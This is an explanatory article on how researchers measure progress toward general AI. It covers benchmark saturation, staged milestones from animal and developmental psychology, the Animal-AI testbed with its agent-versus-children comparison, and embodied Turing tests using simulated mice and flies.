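# Measuring progress toward general AI with staged milestones and time-to-breakthrough metrics

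## Two ways of tracking progress toward general AI

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

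Researchers can track progress toward general AI in two ways. One is to set out staged milestones, an ordered series of abilities or levels in which later ones count as more progress, and check which of them AI has reached. Several such series come from comparative psychology (behaviour and cognition across animal species), developmental psychology (how abilities change with age) and psychometrics (the design of mental tests). The other way is to use a time-to-breakthrough metric, which measures the time between successive breakthroughs, or how long a problem stays open after someone poses it. If those times are shrinking, progress may be speeding up.

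### A disputed target and tests that saturate

In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and said that AGI might have arrived or might be imminent. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither Huang nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named a definition or a test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers on both sides of the question. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived years ago with language models, because a system that masters language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first.

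Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about AGI. A similar disagreement arose in 2023, after a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed on what the model did but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. A survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

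The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this gap to adoption, since full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as someone to build them. It also reports that a question's wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

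Even if everyone agreed on a definition of general AI, the scale would have no fixed top, because there is no undisputed general AI to calibrate it against, as thermometer makers could calibrate theirs against the freezing and boiling points of water. Forecasters have a similar problem. No forecast of AGI has been resolved in a way that everyone accepts, so they cannot check which early signs were reliable.

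Researchers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Benchmarks become saturated when the best systems score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would often produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart.

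Suppose the best model gets 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best gets 90%. Akhtar and colleagues treat the test as if it had 100 questions, the square root of its actual size, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. The standard error is then about four percentage points, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78. An index of 0.7 or higher counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model had scored 80%, the index would have been about 0.002.

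Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the sample, 29 had high or very high saturation. That probably overstates how many the models had mastered, because the index depends on the gap between models' scores, so five models all scoring about 30% would also produce a high value. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (55% of those over five years old, 43% of those under two), though this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

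A benchmark saturates when models' scores bunch near its ceiling. If the test is sound, this is good news because the models have learned to do the task, but the test can no longer measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so tracking progress over decades requires a measure that remains useful after individual tests saturate.

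### Staged milestones

Animal-AI is a virtual arena where AI agents take tests from animal research. In one test, food is behind a wall from the start, and the agent can find it by wandering around until the food comes into view. In a harder test, the food starts in plain sight and then moves behind the wall. In the *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) version, a barrier divides the space behind the wall, with the food on one side and a hole on the other, so the agent has to remember which way the food went. An agent that passes only the easier test can search but seems to lack object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. It has reached the first stage on a scale that runs from searching to object permanence.

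The scale assumes that abilities come in an order and that machines follow the same order. There are reasons to doubt this. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), researchers hatched chicks in darkness and raised some of them in an artificial world where objects went behind one screen and turned up behind another. The chicks still expected an object to be behind the screen it had moved behind. Chicks have this ability more or less from hatching, whatever they see afterwards, but it was among the hard ones for machines. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) reports that agents in the 2019 Animal-AI competition did much better at navigation than at object permanence.

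In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain why AI systems might not acquire skills in the expected order. Employers test job candidates on specialist skills because they can assume that adults share the more basic ones. A firm hiring a lawyer, for example, does not check whether the lawyer understands that objects still exist when out of sight. AI systems have a different history and architecture from humans, so employers cannot assume they share these basic skills, and an advanced skill is weak evidence of a simple one.

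Researchers find that AI systems have an uneven profile, which many call "jagged": a system is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models across ten mental domains. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, but these single figures hide that the models of the time were strong in knowledge and very weak in storing long-term memories. The unevenness has persisted in later models. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, on a definition limited to intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, but still found parts of many tasks where it fell well behind people.

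Milestones are still useful when a system's profile is uneven, but researchers have to test every stage separately, because reaching a high stage does not show that the system has passed the lower ones.

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, suggested in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) that psychology might supply such stages. Brundage wanted to model AI progress without relying on a single date for "human-level AI", a target that made little sense for systems already far above people in some areas. Comparative psychology distinguishes types and levels of intelligence across species, and Brundage suggested that these might serve as metrics. Theories of how children's thinking develops might indicate which problems would remain hard for AI. Psychometrics offered existing tools such as IQ tests, which researchers had already tried on machines.

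Brundage suggested this as an idea for further work in one short paragraph and did not construct a scale. Brundage also warns that human mental abilities are unlikely to map neatly onto the sub-fields of AI, but still makes a fair case for ordered stages without dates. Knowing a plausible order in which tasks will become easy to automate would help the public and policymakers even if nobody could say when each step would come.

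### What a good milestone needs

A milestone needs a definition clear enough that a sceptic and an enthusiast would agree on whether AI had reached it. "Writes a good novel" is too subjective. "Publishes a book" is clear, but a program called Racter did that in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of odd prose and verse published largely because of the novelty of a computer author. A good milestone should therefore also be hard to reach without the ability it is meant to test. An agent could likewise pass the hidden-food test without understanding object permanence. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) tries out a measurement method on specially created "fraudster" agents, which can behave as if they understand object permanence when they don't.

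The milestone must also bear directly on what people want to know. Programs won at chess by searching through huge numbers of positions, which showed that the game was a worse stand-in for thinking than it had once seemed. The bar exam is a reasonable check on law graduates because they usually have the memory and sustained attention that legal work requires. GPT-4 passed the exam but could not practise law.

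These requirements conflict. Chess and exams are easy to score because they are isolated from the rest of the world, but that isolation also lets a narrow system pass them. Real work is more relevant and harder to fake, but it changes over time. If the milestone is that AI can fix half of the reported faults in public software, AI will soon fix the faults it can. Those that remain will be the ones it can't fix, so the score may fall even as the systems improve.

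Much of this problem concerns what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. An agent might fail the hidden-food test because the food moves too fast for it to follow, and a low score would then be weak evidence that it lacks object permanence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. Most of the benchmarks included a definition of what they measured, but 48% of those definitions were contested.

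Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the results. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models in much the same order, and a benchmark for something else should rank them differently. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, so a good score on it may mostly reflect reasoning. Among tests of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, tests of different abilities agreed about as much as tests of the same ability. This is a problem for staged milestones, because if tests for two successive stages rank systems in the same way, they give little reason to think the stages are distinct.

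Many milestones also judge AI against a human baseline, the scores of a stated group of people on the same test. Only 32% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included such a comparison. Whether a model counts as human-level can depend on who was tested. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. On one set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70%. A model that scores 60% is below that baseline, but would very likely be above one drawn from all adults. Burnell and colleagues propose using a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. When a test saturates and a harder one replaces it, researchers have to recruit people again because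 the old human scores don't apply to the new test.

### Time-to-breakthrough metrics

Suppose a field makes major discoveries in 1900, 1940, 1960 and 1970. The gaps are 40, 20 and 10 years, each half as long as the one before, so one might conclude that the field is accelerating and that the next discovery will come around 1975. Some writers have found similar halving intervals across the whole of history.

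A measure of this kind does not require a definition of general AI, and it cannot saturate as a fixed test does, because the next breakthrough may be in something no test covers. It does depend on "breakthrough" meaning the same thing throughout the series. If a historian adds a lesser discovery from 1920, the gaps become 20, 20, 20 and 10 years, and most of the acceleration is gone. If the historian removes the discovery of 1960 instead, the gaps are 40 and 30. Lists are also likely to exaggerate acceleration, because people remember minor advances from their own time and forget those of a century ago. Recent entries therefore crowd together even if the true rate never changed. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how someone chose the items on a list and not from what the list describes.

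The number of years between discoveries can also shrink because more people are working. Suppose the field had 100 researchers during the 40-year gap, 200 during the 20-year gap and 400 during the 10-year gap. Each discovery then took 4,000 researcher-years, even though the gaps got shorter. This counts as acceleration for someone who wants to know when the next discovery will come, but not for someone who wants to know whether discovery is getting easier.

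Brundage made a version of this point in 2015, arguing that existing ways of evaluating AI were static because they measured what a system could do at one moment. A model that projects progress would have to include time or some measure of effort. Brundage suggested research years adjusted for quality, with computer hardware as a separate variable. The amount of human help also matters. If one AI system proves a theorem after a month of tuning by experts and another proves it unaided, the second result is the greater advance in AI, but a list of breakthroughs would record only a date for each.

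## Animal cognition tests given to AI agents: the Animal-AI testbed

The Animal-AI testbed consists of 900 tests that recreate comparative psychology experiments for AI agents. Researchers from Imperial College London, the University of Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València built it for a 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. When Crosby and Beyret announced the competition, they wrote that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and that it was "now time to tackle the easy ones". AI agents had by then beaten people at Go and StarCraft, but Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* that many animals could do things those agents could not, such as working out where unseen food must be.

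Crosby and colleagues have a narrower target than general AI in the usual sense. They want a single agent with "animal-like general intelligence", one that can handle many unfamiliar physical situations, and they see this as a step towards human-like general intelligence. The testbed has ten levels, ranging from finding food to reasoning about causes.

### The arena and its ten levels

The arena is a square, 40 units on each side, and the agent is a ball one unit across. The agent can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. It receives an image of what is in front of it and a reading of its own speed.

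Green and yellow balls represent food. Touching a green ball ends the test, but touching a yellow one usually doesn't, so the best plan is to collect the yellow balls first. Red balls and red patches of floor end the test in failure, and orange patches drain points. The designers build everything else from walls, tunnels, ramps and movable blocks. Some walls and tunnels are transparent, and some blocks are U-shaped or L-shaped so the agent can use them as tools. The designers can also black out the agent's view for a while.

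An agent loses 1/T of a point at each step, where T is the time limit in steps. With a limit of 500 steps, an agent that takes 200 steps to reach food worth one point finishes with 1 − 200/500 = 0.6. To reach each test's pass mark, an agent generally has to collect as much food as possible within the time limit.

Each level has 30 tasks, and each task has three variants that differ in details such as the starting position. Level 1 has food in an open arena, and level 2 offers choices between better and worse rewards. Level 3 adds obstacles, and level 4 adds areas of dangerous floor. At level 5 the agent has to infer where the food is from where it isn't. Level 6 repeats earlier tasks in strange colours, and level 7 repeats them with the lights going off. Level 8 tests object permanence, level 9 tests comparing quantities, and level 10 tests using objects to get food. In one level 10 task,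 the food lies near a red zone with a block on either side. Pushing the right-hand block would knock the food into the red zone, but pushing the left-hand one would not.

### One task, step by step

In a detour task from level 3, the agent starts in front of a transparent wall with food behind it. To succeed, it has to turn away from the food and go around the end of the wall before its points run out. Psychologists have given similar tasks to dingoes and other animals to test whether they can resist taking the direct route.

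As with the hidden-food test, an agent can pass by wandering, or by memorizing the turns after training on many similar walls. A failure is just as hard to interpret. The agent may be unable to plan a route that leads away from its goal, may not have learned that a transparent wall is solid, or may steer so badly that it runs out of time.

More tests can help explain a detour result. If the agent also fails to reach food across an open floor, its failure on the detour task doesn't show whether it can make detours. If it gets around an opaque wall but not a transparent one, it can probably plan a route, and the more likely problem is the sight of the food or the look of the wall. Moving the gap to the other end of the wall would show whether the agent had only learned to turn left.

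The two best agents in the 2019 competition failed a task of this kind. They crashed into the transparent wall and kept pushing forwards at the food in front of them (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022, *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*).

### Controls from comparative psychology

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) sets out three rules that experimenters follow when testing animals. The animal must already have the basic functions the task assumes, such as moving, seeing shapes and wanting food. Success must require the ability under study. The experimenter must remove any other means of success, such as a scent trail in a maze. To give AI agents the basic functions, the designers supplied a practice arena where the agents could learn, for example, that blocks move when pushed.

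Psychologists also often count only an animal's first encounter with a problem, since later successes may come from learning that particular problem. They also test the same skill in several set-ups. Two tasks in the 2019 competition required an agent to leave one reward alone and wait for better ones to roll down a ramp. Ironbar, the runner-up, solved the first and failed the second, in which the lights also went off at intervals. Trrrrr, the winner, did the reverse. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that neither agent had a general ability to wait and that each layout happened to suit one of them.

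To test for object permanence, an experimenter can put up two screens, one too small to hide the food. An animal that reliably goes to the larger screen has used what it knows about the missing object, while one that looks behind either screen may just be searching.

Researchers need to try their controls on people as well. In a trap-tube experiment, an animal has to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. As a control, the experimenter can move the trap to the top of the tube, where it is harmless. An animal that understands the trap should then ignore it. Adult humans sometimes avoid the harmless trap too, though they know that things don't fall upwards. Without that result, a researcher might take the same behaviour in a crow or an AI agent as proof that it doesn't understand gravity. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation", an inflated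 view of human abilities.

Melanie Mitchell (2025) extended the case for these methods to language models in *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS that drew lessons from experiments on babies and animals. According to the abstract, AI systems beat people on many benchmarks for humanlike abilities but struggle, in ways people don't, with real tasks that need those abilities. Mitchell thinks this may be partly because AI researchers have neglected well-founded experimental protocols, and applies such protocols to language models' reasoning by analogy and visual abstraction.

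According to one attendee's notes, *Invited talk*, one of the problems Mitchell raised was data contamination. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. The standard remedy is to use new test items. *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) also draws on animal research for better ways to test language models.

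### The 2019 competition

The competition kept its tests secret. McGill, Beyret and Halina (2019), in *Challenge Accepted*, explain that animals don't know the exact tasks in advance either. Sixty teams had four months to train an agent, and they could arrange the arena and its objects however they liked. According to *Animal olympics results*, by the AI company GoodAI, entrants knew only the name and a brief description of each of the ten categories, and their only feedback was a score per category.

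The organisers also wrote a simple program for comparison. It adds up the colours on the left and right sides of its view, then steers towards food and away from danger. Crosby and colleagues sort the 900 tests into twelve types for their results. The program passed 73% of the tests in Y-shaped mazes, where the agent usually sees both options at once. It passed none of the tests of detours, object permanence or spatial elimination (finding food by ruling out the places where it can't be), which evidently require more than heading for visible food.

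The same program passed 41% of the numerosity tests, in which the agent should go to the larger amount of food. The competitors that beat it overall also averaged 41%. A larger amount of food usually puts more food-coloured pixels in view, so an agent can often choose correctly without any sense of number, and a random choice between two options would be right half the time. Although these tests are near the top of the scale, passing one is weak evidence that an agent has a sense of number.

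The best entries scored 88% on Y-mazes, 31% on detours, 26% on object permanence and under 10% on tool use. An agent with the best score on every type of test would have passed about 49% of the 900 tests, so the winner passed fewer than half.

Some failures had little to do with the ability under test. On tests of gravity and support, such as predicting where falling food will land, the stronger competitors averaged 31%, compared with 41% for the simple program. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found that many failed to recognise food in the top half of their view, presumably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground.

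Denys Makoviichuk trained Trrrrr with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Makoviichuk gave it a small extra reward for moving upwards so that it would seek out ramps, which help in some tests. But on one object-permanence task, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp and never searched for the food, which had dropped into a hole.

Crosby and colleagues also measured how general each agent was by comparing its average score with the standard deviation of its scores across types of test. An agent that scores 40% on every type has a standard deviation of zero. An agent with the same average that scores 100% on some types and 0% on the rest has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, the largest possible for that average. Only Trrrrr and Ironbar fell on the general side of the line that Crosby and colleagues drew.

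### The comparison with children

The designers had assumed that people would find the tests easy. To check, Voudouris and colleagues chose four tasks at random from each level and turned the 40 tasks into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. They kept 52 of the 59 children who finished. They dropped the other seven for doing badly on level 1, since some had probably had technical trouble. Applying the same filter to the competition's agents left 30. The children watched a two-minute video, practised for as long as they liked and had twice as much time per task as the agents.

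On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so none was impossible in this format. The children did clearly better than the agents on every level except 1 and 2, where the difference was small enough to be chance.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child, counting ties as half. It also gives the percentiles at which the two best agents would have ranked among the children, where 50 is the middle.

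| Level | Chance that an agent outscored a child | Ironbar's percentile | Trrrrr's percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Food retrieval | 35% | 97 | 46 |
| 2. Preferences | 43% | 38 | 72 |
| 3. Static obstacles | 3% | 12 | 4 |
| 4. Avoidance | 17% | 79 | 75 |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | 13% | 33 | 48 |
| 6. Generalisation | 10% | 1 | 18 |
| 7. Internal modelling (lights out) | 19% | 62 | 74 |
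| 8. Object permanence and working memory | 5% | 25 | 0 |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | 14% | 11 | 11 |
| 10. Causal reasoning | 25% | 32 | 21 |

Ironbar and Trrrrr had almost the same overall score, at the 22nd percentile of the children, but very different score profiles. The gap between the agents and the children was smaller at level 10 than at level 3 because the children also did badly at level 10.

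Levels 8, 9 and 10 were hard for both children and agents. Level 10 included tasks modelled on string-pulling, in which the player uses a hook-shaped block to drag food out of a red zone. The average child did poorly, although human infants can solve a physical version at around 42 weeks. The game has no "pull" action, so the player must either turn away from the food to push the hook or reverse into it, and the hook is too big to see all at once. A ten-year-old is unlikely to lack an ability that infants have, so the children's low scores probably reflect the game more than their grasp of cause and effect. The same may be true of the agents' low scores.

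Voudouris and colleagues are cautious about the comparison. The children played at home, where a parent or older sibling may have helped. The researchers didn't record the children's sex or ethnicity, so we don't know how representative the sample was. The scoring also doesn't distinguish a slow, careful agent that ran out of time from one that moved almost at random.

### Whether the levels form an order

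The designers chose the order of the levels themselves. Voudouris and colleagues concede that the divisions are "somewhat arbitrary and anthropocentric" and call for a more objective measure of task complexity. Levels 6 and 7 don't really test higher abilities. Level 6 repeats earlier tasks in new colours to check that an agent isn't relying on colour, which would be a control condition in an animal experiment. Level 7 does something similar with the lights.

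The levels didn't behave like true stages for the competition agents, because coping with a later level didn't guarantee coping with earlier ones. As a group, the agents did worse on levels 3 and 6 than on levels 4, 5 and 7. Trrrrr ranked at the 74th percentile of the children on level 7 but at the 4th percentile on level 3.

Voudouris and colleagues tested the order with Kendall's tau, which compares the levels two at a time. A pair is in the expected order if the later level, which should be harder, has the lower average score. Tau is the number of pairs not in the expected order minus the number that are, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 45 for ten levels. A perfect order of difficulty gives −1, and no order gives about 0. The children's tau was −0.82, which means that 41 of the 45 pairs were in the expected order. The agents' tau was −0.38, which means that 31 pairs were,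 compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

With only ten levels, a tau of −0.38 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the levels had no order of difficulty for the agents. Across the 40 separate tasks, later ones tended weakly to be harder for them, and Ironbar and Trrrrr each had 34 of the 45 pairs of levels in the expected order. The levels seem to roughly track difficulty for agents, with large exceptions.

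The children's results fit the order much better, but they don't show that it is an order of mental development. The children played the levels in sequence, so boredom or tiredness could have lowered their later scores, though practice should have raised them. If the levels followed development, older children should also have got further, but no age group did significantly better overall than another in the main analysis, although the groups were small (7 to 16 children each). The children fell loosely into two groups by performance, which corresponded more closely to how much they had played joystick-controlled video games than to their age.

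Tests from animal research may still have a real order of difficulty for machines, but researchers would have to work it out from the machines' own results. More tasks per ability would help. The Animal-AI library now has more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence alone, compared with the four that the children played.

### Later agents

A 2025 paper, also titled *The Animal-AI Environment*, describes an update of the platform and tests of two newer reinforcement-learning agents. One, Dreamer-v3, builds an internal model of its surroundings and had achieved leading results in the video game Minecraft. The other used the standard form of PPO, a common algorithm. Both trained for 25 million steps on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, then took all 900 tests. Unlike the 2019 entrants, they had already practised on a third of the test items.

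Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have come only 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition. A hand-written program that steers by measuring the distance to objects would have come 27th. An agent that moves at random would have come 60th, one place ahead of PPO.

Trrrrr and Ironbar also used versions of PPO, so agents built on much the same algorithm finished first, second and 61st. Trrrrr trained for longer, 70 million steps, but Ironbar trained for only 20 million. Much of the difference probably came from how their makers adapted the algorithm and designed the training. A score on the testbed therefore partly measures human effort, and a comparison between years would need to account for that.

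### Language models in the arena

Language models avoid part of this problem because nobody has trained them for the arena. *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks that the children had played. Each model tried each task three times, for 12 attempts per level.

The model receives an image of the arena and replies with a short script, in which it can write down its reasoning, move a number of steps or turn a number of degrees. The software runs the script and sends back a new image, and this repeats up to 30 times. In a typical reply, the model might note that the food seems to be behind the agent and then turn the agent 180 degrees.

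All three models completed some tasks on levels 1 and 2. On the upper levels, they had scattered successes on 5, 6 and 8 and almost none on the others. They did not outperform the ten best competition agents at any level, and the children did better than them throughout. Mecattaf and colleagues then showed the models a worked example, much like the video the children had seen, and retested them on the first three levels. The example made little difference overall. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, while Gemini got worse on both.

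These results are hard to interpret because the format held the models back in several ways:

- The children and the competition agents could adjust their movement at every moment, while the models had to commit to a whole movement in advance. They often lined up almost correctly with the food, narrowly missed it and had to turn around.
- The models saw nothing while a script was running, so one that turned 180 degrees could swing straight past food at 90 degrees.
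- The children could learn from one task to the next. The models began each task afresh, because keeping all 40 in memory would have cost too much.

Mecattaf and colleagues accept that difficulty steering may have hidden the models' reasoning ability on some tasks. They conclude only that the models "may" lack the physical common sense of children, and the evidence supports little more than that. The models' success on level 1, the easiest, shows that they could sometimes steer to food, but pushing a block at the right angle takes finer control.

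The language models tested were versions from mid-2024, and models have improved a lot since then. No arena results for newer language models seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how well current models would do on the ten levels. The organisers published all 900 tests after the 2019 competition, so a model tested now may have been trained on descriptions of them. Crosby and colleagues planned a new set of hidden tests for this reason.

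### The objection to the simulated body

The agent in Animal-AI is a rolling ball with a single camera. *Articulated Animal AI* calls this body "rudimentary and unrealistic" because it leaves out any thinking that involves controlling a body. It proposes an agent with four legs and eight joints instead, and adds two levels. Level 11 tests whether the agent can cross rough ground. Level 0 puts food directly in front of the agent, because it has to learn to walk before it can take the other tests.

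The original testbed gave agents a deliberately simple body, because a complicated body or a large set of possible movements creates more ways to fail that have nothing to do with the ability under test. If a legged agent fails to find hidden food, for example, it may have forgotten the food or fallen over. The need for a level 0 tends to support this design choice.

Their reply works less well when the testbed compares different kinds of system, because controls that are simple for one may be awkward for another. Choosing a movement at every step suits a reinforcement-learning agent but is slow and expensive for a language model. The mismatch can also favour machines. The competition agents received their speed as numbers, while the children had to judge it from the screen, which may explain why Ironbar and Trrrrr beat the average child on some lights-out tasks.

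Mecattaf and colleagues suggest letting language models steer moment by moment, or first training them on simple navigation until they can handle the controls. Animal researchers likewise check that an animal can work the apparatus before they draw conclusions from its failures. The training would make a low score on object permanence easier to interpret, but the models would no longer enter the arena untrained.

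## Species as milestones: the embodied Turing test

In Animal-AI, every agent has the same simple body and takes tests of particular abilities. The embodied Turing test instead gives an AI system the body of a particular animal, as a robot or in a simulation. The system passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from that of the living animal. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposed a series of these tests for worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. Its 27 authors come from neuroscience and AI and include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

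In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a judge talks with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Zador and colleagues object that this doesn't test the ability to perceive the world and act in it, which people share with other animals. In their version, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. In 2022 they judged that no AI system was close to passing.

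The embodied Turing test uses a broad definition of general AI, as systems that can do everything a human can, including physical tasks. By that definition, a program that beats everyone at chess is not general AI if it can't take the chess set off the shelf and set up the pieces.

### Why the stages might build on each other

Almost all animals move towards some things, such as food, and away from others, such as threats. More sophisticated abilities depend on this one, such as combining sight and smell to tell food from danger, returning to a remembered place, or weighing a reward against a risk. Zador and colleagues suggest that developers work through such abilities in a series of tests, each building on the one before. They chose these five groups of animals because neuroscientists already know a lot about their bodies, brains and behaviour.

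Species can evolve new physical skills quickly when their environment changes, which suggests that these skills build on a core of perception and movement that species share. Zador and colleagues therefore think an AI system that faithfully reproduced one species might be easy to adapt to others, perhaps even to humans. They also cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1988 that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and depends on much older knowledge of how to perceive and move. They conclude that matching animals is most of the work of building general AI.

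However, they note that worms have most of the abilities on their list to some extent. The five stages would then differ mainly in how well each animal does these things, so it is hard to say what new ability a system shows by passing the fish test after the fly test.

### How behavioural records could give a score

Researchers can film animals from several angles and reconstruct their posture in three dimensions. For some species, these records cover much of the ethogram, the inventory of the species' behaviors. Researchers could score an artificial rat by comparing its speeds, postures and use of time with those of real rats. Zador and colleagues call for standard tests but do not set a passing score.

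Real rats also differ from each other, so a virtual rat doesn't need to match any one of them exactly. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the gap between a model and an animal should be no larger than the gap between one animal and another. Suppose researchers film ten rats, measure how each divides its time among activities, and find that two rats typically differ by 8 percentage points. They then compare the virtual rat with each of the ten. It passes if it typically differs from them by about 8 points and fails if it differs by 25.

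A statistical test checks whether the two sets of differences could come from the same distribution. A model passes if the test finds no clear difference, so a study with very few rats would be too easy to pass.

Feather and colleagues also want the model's internal activity to match recordings from animals' brains, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. That requirement makes sense for a model of the brain, but it is less relevant to an AI milestone, since a system that can forage as well as a rat has that ability whatever process produces it.

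The result can depend on which behaviour researchers measure. In *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025), eight mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blasted them with air if it caught them. An AI agent did the same task in simulation. Their success rates were similar, at 86% of runs for the mice and about 80% for the agent. But the mice visited 77% of the arena and the agent only 21%, and the overlap between the places they visited was 21%. About 70% of the mice's routes followed the walls, while none of the agent's did. The mice often waited near the entrance before setting out, while the agent went straight for the goal.

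The agent would clearly fail an embodied Turing test, but that doesn't show it lacked an ability. It gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one if the robot caught it, so a quick dash was a reasonable way to collect points. When Han and colleagues made bad experiences count 200 times as much in training and discouraged actions whose value was uncertain, the overlap with the mice rose to 86%. Much of the original difference seems to have come from the weight the reward gave to danger.

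A system can also fail the test by being too capable. A virtual rat that never got lost would be easy to tell from a real one. The test measures how closely a system resembles an animal, not whether it is at least as capable.

*CheeseBench* (2026) uses success rates instead. It gives language models simplified versions of rodent laboratory tasks, such as a water maze in which a mouse must find a hidden platform. The rodent baselines are 85% for the water maze and 90% for a lever-pressing task, but the researchers estimated them from published learning curves and treat them as order-of-magnitude figures. Their version of the maze replaces swimming with moves on a grid, so it still tests memory for places but removes most of the difficulty of controlling a body.

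### Simulated flies

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, used microscope images of a real fruit fly to build a virtual one with 67 body parts. They trained one neural network to fly and another to walk, rewarding both for following the recorded paths of real flies. On 56 flights not used in training, the flight network's median position error was a quarter of a millimetre, about a twelfth of the fly's length, and its median orientation error was under five degrees. The walking fly kept about as many feet on the ground as real flies do, averaging 3.9 of its six at one centimetre per second and 3.1 at four centimetres per second.

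The virtual fly's movements differed from those of real flies in some details. Real flies changed their wingbeat rate by up to 40 beats per second during manoeuvres, but the virtual fly changed its rate by at most about 10. It also adjusted its front legs more when turning left than when turning right, which real flies don't do.

A bigger limitation is that both networks follow instructions about where to go next. In another test, the virtual fly used simulated eyes to steer through a winding trench, but the researchers still set its speed and height. It flew with its legs locked and walked with its wings folded, so it never had to take off or land. Vaxenburg and colleagues reproduced parts of a fly's movement very closely, but a real fly also has to decide when to fly, where to go and what to do when it arrives.

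Other groups start from the connectome, a map of the connections between an animal's neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls this building from the bottom up, as opposed to working down from recorded behaviour. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a simulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released the brain model, which came from earlier research, but not the new part connecting it to the body.

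In September 2026, people posted videos of fly connectomes apparently playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) checked the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not run the full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber system had trained heavily on one music track, could not play others and made little use of its visual input.

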